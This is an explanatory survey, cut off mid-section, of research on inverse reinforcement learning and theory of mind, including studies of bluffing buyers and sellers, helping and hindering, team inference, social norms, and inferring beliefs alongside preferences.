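Much of what people do depends on other people. They hold doors, wait in queues, and hide their interest in a house they want to buy. Standard IRL leaves out their reasons for doing these things. It assumes that the actor acts alone, treats other people as at most part of its surroundings, takes no account of being watched, and cares only about its own rewards. An observer who makes these assumptions can treat any effort or sacrifice as a sign of what the actor likes.

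*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of inference naive. In its example, a colleague walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine, so she probably values good coffee highly. That conclusion is safe if the observer only wants to find good coffee, but less safe if the observer sets the café's prices, because a customer who expected to pay more for showing her taste would have a reason to hide it.

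### A buyer who hides its tastes

Alon and colleagues simulated a buyer and a seller who meet only once. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees this choice and knows both distances, but does not know the buyer's tastes. It then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one of them. The values of the two fruits to the buyer add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer's total reward is:

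*(value of first fruit − distance walked) + (value of second fruit − price paid)*

The seller's reward is the price it receives.

A naive buyer makes each choice separately, without considering what the seller will learn from the first one. A naive seller expects this and uses Bayesian IRL to infer the buyer's tastes, assuming at first that all tastes are equally likely. If the buyer fetches an apple from 8 steps away when an orange was 2 steps away, the apple is probably worth at least 8 to the buyer. The seller prices it just under 8, and the buyer will almost certainly still buy it.

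A buyer who foresees this can do better. Suppose the apple is 1 step away, the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values oranges at 10 and apples at 0. If nobody makes random mistakes, its two possible first moves compare like this:

| First fruit | Reward from the first fruit | Seller's price for an orange | Reward from buying an orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10 − 9 = 1 | About 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 2 |
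| Apple | 0 − 1 = −1 | About 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 |

If the buyer fetches the orange, the naive seller concludes that oranges are worth at least 9 to the buyer. If the buyer takes the apple, the seller learns only that apples are worth at least 1 to the buyer, which is true of most possible buyers, so the seller prices both fruits at about 5. The buyer therefore takes an apple it does not want to get a cheaper orange later.

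In the simulations, buyers who planned ahead took the apple regardless of their tastes if it was within about 2 steps. They also bluffed more subtly. When the apple is 7 steps away, a naive buyer favours it if its value to the buyer is above 7, but a buyer who plans ahead favours it only above about 7.5. A planning buyer who values the apple at just under 7.5 therefore seems to like apples less than it really does, and pays less for one later.

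A wary seller knows that buyers bluff. It learns nothing when a buyer chooses a very close apple, because every buyer would, so it sets the same prices however close the apple was. As the distance grows, a buyer has to go further to bluff, so the seller raises the price of the apple, but by less than a naive seller would. Once the apple is further away than the orange, fetching it is strong evidence again, because a bluffer would have taken the orange.

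The buyer in Alon and colleagues' study bluffed because it had a model of the seller and their interests conflicted, although it was not rewarded for deception itself. If the seller had wanted the buyer to pay less, the buyer would have had no reason to hide its tastes. People who know they are being observed can also behave more informatively, as when they deliberately teach a machine, or change their behaviour in other ways, as when users adapt to a ranking algorithm.

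A bluff is worse for a naive observer than a random mistake because it pushes the observer's conclusions in the direction that benefits the actor, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations. These results come from simulations, and Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people would follow the same strategies.

### Reasoning about the other's reasoning

Each of these buyers and sellers has a model of a simpler opponent. This is recursive theory of mind, in which one agent reasons about what another thinks, including what the other thinks about the first agent.

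| Agent | Opponent it expects | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | None | Takes the fruit with the best value for the walk |
| Naive seller | Naive buyer | Infers tastes from the choice and the distances |
| Bluffing buyer | Naive seller | Takes a close fruit to hide its tastes |
| Wary seller | Bluffing buyer | Ignores choices that a bluffer would make |
| Buyer who expects wariness | Wary seller | Bluffs much as before, with small changes when the fruits are about equally far away |

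The last buyer gains little from its extra reasoning because the wary seller leaves it few ways to mislead. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in settings like this one.

The computation required keeps growing as the actor reasons more deeply about other agents. The framework extends the POMDP, which models an actor who is unsure about the state of the world, by making the actor also unsure about other agents' beliefs and desires. If there are *M* possible models of the other agent, reasoning to depth *k* requires solving *Mᵏ* POMDPs. With ten possible models, that means 10 POMDPs at depth 1 and 1,000 at depth 3. Planning over a limited number of steps in this framework is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-hard problems.

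People seem to reason only a few levels deep about each other's thinking. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate from behavioural game theory that the average depth is 1.6 levels, and Langley and colleagues note that even adults struggle with tasks about what one person thinks another person is thinking. Observers therefore do not have to consider very deep reasoning, but they still have to estimate how deeply a particular actor reasons.

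Overestimating this depth also causes errors. Each agent in the simulations assumes that the other reasons exactly one level less deeply, so a wary seller who meets a naive buyer discards honest evidence. In a related repeated game, Alon and others found that agents that reasoned deeply when it was unwarranted stopped trusting each other and lost reward. Like *β*, the assumed depth is part of the observer's behavioural model, and it can be too high or too low.

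### Helping and hindering

People also act to affect what happens to others. If Dana carries a heavy box to Ruth's car, an observer who considers only Dana's own rewards has to conclude that Dana likes carrying boxes or likes having them in that car. The observer would then predict that Dana will carry the next box there too, even if Ruth has gone home by train.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, put one actor's reward inside another's:

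*reward of helper = ρ × expected reward of the other − cost of own action*

A positive *ρ* describes someone who helps and a negative *ρ* someone who hinders. If each move reduces the helper's utility by 1 and *ρ* is 5, she would make three moves to bring the other actor a reward of 1, because 5 × 1 − 3 = 2. With *ρ* = 1, she would stay where she was. The observer has to infer the other actor's goal and the helper's attitude to it together.

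They tested this model with 20 adults, who watched two figures move around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The larger figure could push the smaller one, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also move a boulder. The experimenters stopped each scenario at four points, giving 96 clips, and asked the participants what each figure was trying to do. They compared the answers about the larger figure with the predictions of the inverse planning model and of a rule based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. The table gives the correlations with people's answers.

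| Judgement | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Going to the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Going to the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The cues were slightly better than inverse planning for ordinary goals and equally good at separating social goals from ordinary ones. They were much worse at distinguishing helping from hindering, because the same movement can do either. A push towards the flower helps a small figure that wants the flower but hinders one that wants the tree. The cue rule also transferred poorly. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people's answers was only 0.42.

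The inverse planning model also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the ranges of its reward parameters partly for how well they fitted the clips. Even so, it missed a kind of helping that people recognised. In one scenario, the small figure was already close to the flower when the large one moved up and pushed it a step closer. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small figure could easily have got there alone and the large one could have saved itself the effort. A reward based only on the other person's expected gain does not explain why people often help when it makes little difference or when the goal is probably out of reach.

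### Inferring who is on whose team

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that infers from actors' movements which of them are on the same team. When there are only two actors, an observer just has to decide whether each is helping, hindering or ignoring the other. Three actors can be divided into teams in five ways: all together, all separate, or any pair against the remaining actor.

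In the game, three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. One hunter can catch a hare alone and earn 1 point. Catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who split 20 points. The model treats a team as a single planner that chooses every member's moves to maximize the team's total points, and each member then carries out its part. A hunter outside the team chooses the best response to what it expects the others to do. The observer uses this model in reverse, inferring the teams from the hunters' moves.

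Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's ratings resembled theirs whether three, two or no hunters were working together. In one scene, two hunters seemed about to corner a stag until one of them went for a hare, and both the people and the model quickly stopped rating them as likely partners. In another scene, people were quicker than the model to rate two hunters as cooperating. The match improved when the model started with a higher probability of cooperation.

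When people predicted the hunters' next moves instead, the model's predictions correlated with theirs at over 0.7. A model that reasoned recursively about the other hunters but could not plan as a team did worse. This suggests that people expect a team to act differently from several self-interested planners who anticipate each other's moves.

In these scenes, an observer could have guessed the teams by a simpler rule, watching who moved towards whom, because hunters who cooperated had to converge on the same stag. Shum and colleagues propose further tests in which hunters open doors for each other or block someone's way, where that rule would fail. They also acknowledge that the calculation scales poorly with the number of actors. People deal with larger groups partly by using cues such as clothing or language, which narrow the possible teams but can also produce biased judgements.

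### More actors, more ambiguity

A single actor's behaviour already fits many reward functions. Interaction between actors adds another source of ambiguity, because each actor's behaviour can also depend on what it expects from the others.

Researchers often assume that such a group has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a single equilibrium reveals little about what people want. Suppose an observer sees two hunters who always hunt the stag together. The observer can infer only that neither would gain by hunting a hare while the other hunts the stag, and learns nothing about what either would want if the other stopped cooperating.

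The table gives one hunter's rewards in three games that all fit this behaviour. The first uses the points from the experiment by Shum and colleagues, and the other two are examples from Freihaut and Ramponi. The other hunter's rewards are the same with the roles reversed.

| This hunter | Other hunter | Points from the experiment | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 10 | 2 | 2 |
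| Hare | Stag | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare | Hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

If the other hunter switches to hares, this hunter should switch too in the first game, but should keep hunting the stag alone in both alternatives. A machine that had inferred either alternative would therefore give this hunter bad advice as soon as the other switched, even though its inference fit all the earlier hunts perfectly.

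For a single actor, all optimal policies earn the same total reward, but equilibria between several actors can differ greatly in value. In the first game, both hunters going for hares is also an equilibrium, but each earns 1 point instead of 10. An observer who knew the rewards exactly still could not tell which equilibrium the hunters would settle on.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose a model in which each actor also gets some reward for acting unpredictably. The model has only one possible equilibrium. Its actors occasionally choose something other than their best action, so the observer sees some of the behaviour that a perfectly regular pair would never show. The amount of data needed is still a problem, because their limit on the number of samples, which they derived for observers of a perfectly regular equilibrium, rises in proportion to the number of combinations of actions. With five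 actions each, two actors have 25 combinations and five actors have 3,125.

The equilibrium assumption is also doubtful for people who have just met, because they may not know each other's goals. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) therefore infer rewards in two phases. Starting with a list of plausible reward functions for each team member, they first use Bayes' rule to estimate what a teammate would have believed about that member's goals at each moment. They then run maximum-entropy IRL separately for each member, simulating the others according to these changing beliefs.

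The method was tested on a simulated rescue team, a medic and an explorer who both had to be present to evacuate a victim. The table gives the medic's main reward weights. For the middle column, the method was given the explorer's true rewards, and for the last, it had to choose among three approximate reward functions.

| What the medic values | True weight | Explorer's rewards known | Explorer's rewards estimated |
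|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The inferred weights reproduced the team's behaviour fairly well. A simulated medic with the true weights took part in an average of 2.9 evacuations per run, compared with 2.8 and 2.7 for the two sets of inferred weights. The medic often waited because it could do nothing until the explorer found a victim or arrived to help, but the inferred weights put about as much value on waiting as on evacuating people. An adviser who took these weights literally might arrange for the medic to wait more.

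The list of possible teammates mattered even more. When the method assumed that each actor believed its teammate had exactly the opposite goals, the inferred weights never converged. No reward for the medic could explain why it kept calling for help from an explorer who supposedly wanted the rescue to fail. The results show that the method can handle uncertainty about teammates, but Wu and colleagues tested only simulated actors, so the results don't show how well it would describe human teams.

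### Wanting to be seen as fair

An actor may also care about the observer's opinion for its own sake. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied this with a British television game. Two players each secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who wanted only money would have no reason to split, yet contestants do so about half the time.

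Their model gives each player weights for money, for not ending up ahead of the other player and for not ending up behind. Suppose the pot is $100,000, Arthur expects Bella to split, and his weight for not ending up ahead is 0.6. Leaving out the model's adjustment for large sums, stealing is worth $100,000 to him minus 0.6 × $100,000 for ending up ahead, or $40,000. Splitting is worth $50,000, so he splits.

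Arthur might also split because the audience is watching. The model has him predict what the audience would infer about his motives from each choice, and factor in how much he values that reputation. The observer then infers Arthur's motives by inverting this whole planning process, which includes the audience's inverse planning. When Arthur split, both the model and the people in the study inferred that he cared less about money, and more about appearing to care less about it, than if he had stolen.

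An observer cannot tell from one choice whether a player cares about fairness or wants to seem fair. A version of the game without an audience would help, because only a player who cared about fairness itself would still have a reason to split. This is like the roadworks in the earlier example, except that the change is in who is watching.

Houlihan and colleagues then used the inferred motives to predict which emotions people would expect a player to feel. Their model compares the outcome of the game with what the player wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. They used ratings from 554 people to learn how these comparisons relate to 20 emotions, then tested the predictions against ratings from 1,512 others, who also saw a photo and a short description of each player. They measured the match with a coefficient that equals 1 only if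 the predictions and ratings are identical.

| Model | Match with people's predictions |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 |
| Does not infer motives from the player's choice | 0.762 |
| Considers only money | 0.663 |

The money-only model could not explain why people expected a player who had split the pot to feel about as much joy as one who had stolen all of it. It also did badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. This may be partly because it had only two quantities, while the full model had 19. The second row is a fairer test of inverse planning, because that model kept all 19 quantities but did not update its estimate of the player's motives. Its score of 0.762 suggests that people can predict many emotions from the result of the game and players' typical motives, and that inferring a particular player's motives improves the predictions moderately.

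The study measured only what observers expect players to feel, and those expectations may be wrong. But it shows that an inverse planning model can include reputation and fairness. According to Ho and Griffiths, other researchers have included moral values and norms, judgements of responsibility, and social groups in such models.

### Roles and rules

People can sometimes predict what someone will do without knowing anything about what that person wants. When Ruth orders a coffee, she expects the barista to make it. If a colleague takes over halfway through, she expects the colleague to finish it. She can make both predictions without having seen any behaviour that would let her infer either person's rewards.

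Jara-Ettinger, who proposed treating theory of mind as IRL in 2019, now argues that people use a separate ability to understand behaviour shaped by social roles. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) distinguish an intuitive theory that explains people's unconstrained behaviour by their mental states from one that explains behaviour by roles, such as barista and customer, and the rules that come with them. They propose that people have a kind of grammar for combining roles into models of whole groups, which lets them quickly understand an unfamiliar organisation. On this view, inverse planning could be a good account of how people infer mental states but still leave out much of how they understand each other.

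The essay *Naïve normativity* goes further, arguing that observers may not need to work out the mental causes of even flexible behaviour. They can instead match the situation to the group's norms and expect a person to do what someone in that role should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Social sanctions usually help enforce these rules.

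There is some evidence that roles guide expectations quickly. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Aaron Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger (2024) had people read short stories at their own pace. What readers expected characters to do and know depended on the characters' roles. Readers were more surprised by events that did not fit a role, and more likely to misremember them. In a later paper, the same researchers also tested whether readers treat people in the same job as interchangeable. In one of the paper's stories, described by Silicon Canals in *I need this truck moved, you’re making me late for work*, someone borrows a computer from one hotel employee and asks another for the password. The researchers argue that readers treat such people as interchangeable, and quickly enough to affect how long they take to read a sentence.

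These findings show that people use roles, but people may still reason about minds when they do. A reader could take the second hotel employee's role as evidence that the employee knows the password, and then include that knowledge in an ordinary planning model. The role would supply a prior over the employee's beliefs. This would save a lot of computation, since the reader would not have to infer each employee's beliefs from scratch, but the reader would still need the planning model.

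### Writing a norm as a reward or a constraint

A defender of IRL can reply that an observer can include norms in the model. The observer can add a reward for following a rule or a penalty for breaking it, or treat the rule as a constraint that removes forbidden actions from those the actor considers. Either way, the observer can still run the planning model backwards, but has more to infer.

Aaron Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*, tried the first approach. Their participants read about a freelance worker called Teal, who repeatedly chose between two of four tasks, two of which paid. The model gives each task a personal reward and adds the same extra reward to both paid tasks:

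*reward of a paid task = how much Teal likes it + how much Teal cares about the job*

This creates a new ambiguity. If Teal cared 0.3 more about the job but liked each paid task 0.3 less, every choice would stay the same, so watching more choices at work would never show which description was right. The model still gives an answer because its priors limit how large each reward can be, and these priors determine how much of Teal's behaviour it attributes to Teal's tastes and how much to the job. What Teal does on a day off would be much better evidence, as long as the job has no influence then.

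In the first experiment, 50 adults saw 21 sets of four choices and rated how much Teal cared about the job and liked each task. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with their average ratings. Counting how often Teal chose each task gave 0.92, and dividing that count by how often the task was on offer gave 0.89. These differences were not statistically significant. However, the counting rules could give only a few different answers. In five out of six groups of cases that a counting rule treated as identical, the Bayesian model predicted some of the remaining differences. From this and a second experiment, the researchers conclude that people use a mixture of simple strategies and structured inference.

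An observer's predictions also depend on whether it models a social rule as a penalty or as an absolute constraint. Suppose Dana waits in a queue, although pushing in would save her time that she values at 2. The observer can conclude that the penalty for pushing in is probably more than 2, or that Dana does not consider pushing in at all. Now suppose someone faints and Dana needs to get water from the counter. If the penalty is 3, the need for water will outweigh it and she will push in. If the rule is an absolute constraint, she will wait. Both models fit ordinary queues equally well, but their predictions differ in an emergency, when a wrong prediction could do the most harm.

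An observer that treats a norm as one of Dana's desires will also apply it where it does not hold. If Dana stays quiet in a library, a machine might infer that Dana likes silence and stop playing music at home. To avoid this, it has to model where each rule applies, to whom, and how strictly. Its set of possible rules also has to include the right one, but a larger set slows the inference and makes it easier to explain any puzzling action by adding another rule.

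According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a norm that someone has adopted both guides her actions and serves as a standard for evaluating behaviour. A model with a penalty on Dana's own queue-jumping predicts that she will wait, but it needs another term to predict that she will object when a stranger pushes in. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their model of teams does not easily capture norms or punishment either.

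Some roles also change what an action can achieve. Scoring a goal and officiating at a wedding, two examples from Noyes, Keil and Dunham's *Institutional Actors*, are possible only because football and marriage exist as institutions. The paper studied whether children understand that people can perform such actions only if the community recognises their role. If a guest says the officiant's words, the couple does not become married. In a planning model, this difference between officiant and guest belongs in the transition probabilities, because an observer who put it in the reward function would conclude that the guest did not want the couple to marry.

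## Studies of beliefs and causal models

A reward function leaves out how the world works, including what an officiant's words can achieve. It also leaves out how the actor thinks the world works and what produced the actor's desires.

Suppose Dana walks to the same café every morning, and Ruth wants to predict what Dana will do if something changes. If roadworks close the street, Ruth needs to know where the other streets lead and whether Dana has heard about the roadworks, because otherwise Dana will set off down the closed street. If the barista, a friend of Dana's, takes another job, Ruth needs to know whether Dana came for the coffee or the company.

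### A mistake that looks like a preference

Suppose Dana can walk to the café by a road, which takes 8 minutes, or through a park, which takes 6. Each minute of walking has a reward of −1, and Dana otherwise likes both routes equally. But Dana wrongly thinks the park takes 10 minutes. With *β* = 1, Dana takes the road 88% of the time.

Ruth knows how long both routes take and assumes that Dana does too. Someone who cared only about time would then take the road on just 12% of trips, so Ruth concludes that Dana dislikes the park as much as she dislikes four minutes of walking.

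| | Dana | Ruth's model of Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes Dana thinks the park takes | 10 | 6 |
| Dislike of the park, in minutes of walking | 0 | 4 |
| Chance of taking the road now | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of taking the road after learning the true times | 12% | 88% |

Ruth's model fits Dana's walks perfectly and would keep fitting them for years, but it fails once Dana looks at a map. Until then, Ruth may also keep Dana away from picnics. Showing Dana the map is a good experiment because it changes what Dana believes without changing what Dana likes.

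It can be useful to assume that an agent's beliefs are correct when the agent knows more than the observer. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with a formula for inferring an agent's goal and beliefs together, then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting state, and multiplies each one's weight by the probability of each observed action under that combination. The observer can therefore also learn about the world from the agent's behaviour. If Dana takes the road, Ruth might conclude that the park gate is locked. That would be reasonable if Dana had just walked past the gate, but not if Dana was relying on an old map.

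### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Standard IRL treats the world model as known and infers the rewards. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead gave people tasks with known rewards and inferred how people thought their actions worked. They proposed using these inferred beliefs to infer what people wanted in other tasks. For example, if Ruth asks Dana to get to the café as fast as possible, Dana's taste in scenery no longer matters much, so taking the road is evidence of how long Dana thinks each route takes.

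The method assumes that people choose actions by an exponential rule like Boltzmann's, but with Q-values calculated from their own world model. It looks for the transition probabilities that make their actions most likely. One task is not enough to identify these probabilities, because anything a person does to reach a target is consistent with a belief that every button leads straight to it. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same belief has to explain the person's actions in all of them. The method can also limit the search to beliefs in which each button has an effect that some button really has.

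Reddy and colleagues first tested their method for inferring beliefs on simulated users moving around a grid of 49 squares. The users were mistaken about what the buttons did. Pressing "left", for example, moved them down. A standard maximum-entropy method, which assumed that users knew what the buttons did, failed to learn their rewards. It learned accurate rewards when the researchers gave it the beliefs they had inferred from other tasks, whose rewards were known. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the method given the inferred beliefs. Reddy and colleagues say that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find in practice.

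They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players tended to crash as though they underestimated gravity, and their actions best fit the physics of a slower version of the game. To help them, the researchers used a program that worked out what each key press would have done in the slower game, then took whichever action came closest to that in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

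This is only indirect evidence that the method found the players' real beliefs, which nobody knows. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier whatever a player believes. The study compared the help only with no help. The players' goal was known throughout, so the only evidence that inferring beliefs improves the inference of rewards comes from the simulated users.

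Reddy and colleagues point out that a player might instead know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Explaining the physics would not help this player much, although it would help one with a mistaken belief. The two kinds of player could behave the same way until someone explained the physics to them.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

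Neuroscientists often can't determine what an animal wants separately from what it believes. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) therefore infer both at once in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They assume that an animal always does what is best according to its own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. They call such behaviour rational but not optimal.

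One test used a task called catching fireflies. A target flashes on the ground in a virtual world, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to where the target was. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to use the apparent motion of the ground to estimate how far it has gone. An agent that keeps stopping short might overestimate its speed, or it might decide that going farther isn't worth the effort.

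The researchers describe each possible agent by a list of numbers that covers both its rewards and its beliefs about the task. They first train a neural network to act well for every list, so they do not have to solve a new planning problem for each one. Then they adjust the numbers until the network's behaviour matches the observed agent's as closely as possible. Noise in the agent's nervous system distorts what it senses, and the observer cannot see the result, so the method averages over many samples of what the agent might have sensed.

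Kwon and colleagues tested their method on 500 attempts by a simulated agent, and it recovered parameters close to the agent's true ones. The agent was rational in the sense that the method assumes, so the experiment tested whether the calculation works, not whether animals behave this way. They planned to apply the method to real animals later. An animal that acted from habit would violate the assumption, and the method would have to attribute the habit to a belief or a reward.

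### The assumptions that separate beliefs from preferences

Inferring beliefs adds many unknowns. In the earlier example in which Dana is either at home or in a café, Dana's policy consists of two numbers, and Ruth already has to infer four rewards. If Ruth also has to infer Dana's discount factor and where Dana thinks each of the four actions leads, there are nine unknowns. More observations of the same policy would not add equations.

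McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, studied a more general version of this problem. An observer knows exactly how a system would respond to any series of inputs, and looks for a goal and beliefs about the environment that would make this behaviour optimal. They proved that every system has at least one such description, although it may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the goal is equally likely to be reached whatever the system does. Usually many descriptions fit the same system. Unlike standard IRL, their framework combines the goal and the beliefs in a single description.

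They also found that the goal can affect which beliefs an observer may attribute. Suppose Ruth has two addresses, and Dana wants at least one invitation to reach her. Dana has already sent one to the first address. Dana's next step matters only if that invitation did not arrive, so the best choice is to write to the second address. An observer could describe Dana as now believing that the first invitation did not arrive, even though Dana may think it probably did.

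Researchers who want a single answer have to assume part of it. Rawat and Rust explain that even if the actor's beliefs match the real probabilities, the observer needs more information to infer the rewards, such as the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. One study of people reading serialised fiction assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero.

A wrong anchor can seriously mislead the observer. In the home and café example, Ruth recovers the original rewards if she knows that an hour is worth 0 at home and 2 in the café. If she wrongly assumes that an hour in the café is worth −1, she gets exactly the rewards that potential shaping produced. Those rewards fit everything Dana does but give the wrong prediction during the roadworks.

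The table compares what four approaches assume. All of them also assume some rule for how the actor chooses.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations with anchor actions | Beliefs are correct; one reward in each state is known | The other rewards |
| The study of tennis servers | Servers want only to win the game; their beliefs have a simple form | Beliefs about each serve direction |
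| Reddy and colleagues | Rewards are known in some tasks; beliefs do not change | Beliefs, then rewards in other tasks |
| Kwon and colleagues | Rewards and beliefs have a known form; the actor plans optimally given its beliefs | Rewards and beliefs together |

The safest of these assumptions is probably that a tennis player wants to win, since the rules of a match leave little room for other aims. Few everyday activities limit people's aims this much. An observer who wants to know how long Dana thinks the route through the park takes can have Dana race to the café, but must then assume that Dana acts on the same beliefs on an ordinary morning.

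### Beliefs and desires with more structure

Even with the right assumptions, an observer can infer only what the model can represent. Jara-Ettinger argues that IRL models represent both beliefs and desires in the wrong form.

The models usually give an agent a probability for every possible state of the world, but people seem to attribute far fewer beliefs to each other. In Jara-Ettinger's example, Sally takes a sip from a coffee cup and spits it out, and we infer that she did not know it contained leftover wine. We do not consider whether she knows the speed of sound or that she is standing up. But a model that evaluates only complete descriptions of Sally's beliefs has to include everything in its list of states, relevant or not.

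Jara-Ettinger suggests that people start by assuming that others believe much the same as they do, and then look for important differences. In the example of ten cafés that may each be open or shut, Ruth would have only 11 possibilities to consider instead of 1,024 if she assumed that Dana disagrees with her about at most one café. But people who use this shortcut also attribute their own mistakes to others, such as forgetting that a café has a second branch.

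The objection to how models represent desires is that a reward function gives each state a number without recording the reasons for it. For example, Dana's reward for being in a café might combine good coffee, a friend's company and the disadvantage of being late for a meeting. An observer who has learned only the total can predict that Dana will return, but not what Dana will do in a town with different cafés or on a day with no meeting.

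Desires also have a logical structure. Jara-Ettinger notes that someone might like coffee with sugar but neither alone, like coffee and milk but not together, or enjoy coffee only after eating. The weighted sums of features that many IRL methods use cannot represent the first of these desires. If coffee alone and sugar alone each have a value of 0, their sum is also 0. The observer can give "coffee with sugar" its own value, but ten ingredients would require values for 1,024 combinations. Representing a desire for coffee only after eating also requires a state that records whether the person has eaten.

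Jara-Ettinger's proposed repair is to build desires out of simpler propositions, as some theories say people build complicated concepts out of simple ones. The observer infers a proposition, such as "coffee, once I have eaten", and uses it to work out the rewards in each situation. Suppose Dana buys a roll and then a coffee every morning. This fits either a desire for a roll and a coffee or a desire for coffee that depends on having eaten. If Dana has breakfast at home one day, the first desire predicts the usual order, but the second predicts only a coffee.

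The evidence for this repair is limited. Jara-Ettinger cites one study in which a model that inferred such propositions made human-like judgements about desires with a logical and temporal structure. This supports the view that observers think about desires in this way, but not that doing so makes their judgements more accurate. The larger set of possible desires also makes the ambiguity worse. Jara-Ettinger accepts that observers cannot tell from actions alone how many rewards and costs are involved, and concludes that they need strong prior assumptions about which ones usually matter in which situations.

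### Predicting the effect of a change

Most tests of IRL check whether the inferred rewards predict more behaviour of the same kind. The effect of an intervention is harder to predict because an intervention changes one of the causes of the behaviour. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward function that fits behaviour perfectly but is useless for predicting the effects of interventions. An observer can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the actor takes it. For Dana's walk, this gives −0.13 for the road and −2.13 for the park. With *β* = 1, these rewards reproduce Dana's choices exactly, but they don't depend on how long each route takes. If the council built a one-minute path through the park and Dana knew about it, these rewards would still predict the road 88% of the time.

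Simulated robots can fail for a similar reason. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers trained a four-legged "ant" from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. With one method, the learned reward depended on how the original body moved, and the ant failed completely. A second method separated the reward from the part that depended on the body, and the ant developed a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works covers only environments where an action taken in a given state always has the same result and the reward depends only on the state.

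When governments consider policies that nobody has tried, economists need to predict how people would respond. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there was little past variation from which to estimate the effect of lowering it. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred car buyers' preferences under the high tax and simulated their behaviour under other taxes. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The simulation needed a model of the car market as well as the buyers' preferences, because a tax affects what people can sell their old cars for.

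Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behavior. If rain adds one minute to both of Dana's routes and Dana knows it, the mistaken belief and the dislike of the park both still predict that she takes the road 88% of the time. Ruth doesn't need to know which explanation is right to predict Dana's route in this case, but she does when the rain floods only the park.

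Explaining what someone did can require even more than predicting what they will do. Suppose Ruth asks whether Dana would have taken the park this morning if Dana had known the true times. Ruth has to infer Dana's beliefs and tastes from the walk, change only the belief about the times, and run the planning model forwards again. Suppose she initially thought the mistaken belief and a dislike of the park were equally likely. Both made it 88% probable that Dana would take the road, so seeing her take it leaves them equally likely. With the true times, Dana would have taken the park 88% of the time if she had only been mistaken, and 12% of the time if she disliked the park. Ruth's answer is therefore 50%, even though either explanation predicts Dana's actual walks very well.

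### Causal models proposed in 2026

A causal model makes these changes explicit. It lists the causes of behaviour separately and specifies what affects what, so that a researcher can alter one and leave the rest alone. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a neural network around such a model:

*preferences → kind of place wanted → destination ← beliefs*

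The destination then determines the path. The network was tested on simulated pedestrians who walked between 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat or attend class. Every place was open, but pedestrians could wrongly believe that up to five were closed, and they never chose a destination they believed was closed.

The network's input was ten of a pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimated the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from the fifteen past trips, then predicted the destination from these estimates and the current path. For example, a pedestrian who used to go to a place often but has stopped may believe it is closed. During training, the researchers gave the network the pedestrians' destinations and also their true preferences and beliefs, which no record of real people's movements contains.

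The table shows how often several methods picked the right destination when pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were not in the training data. None of the pedestrians in the last two columns were in the training data either.

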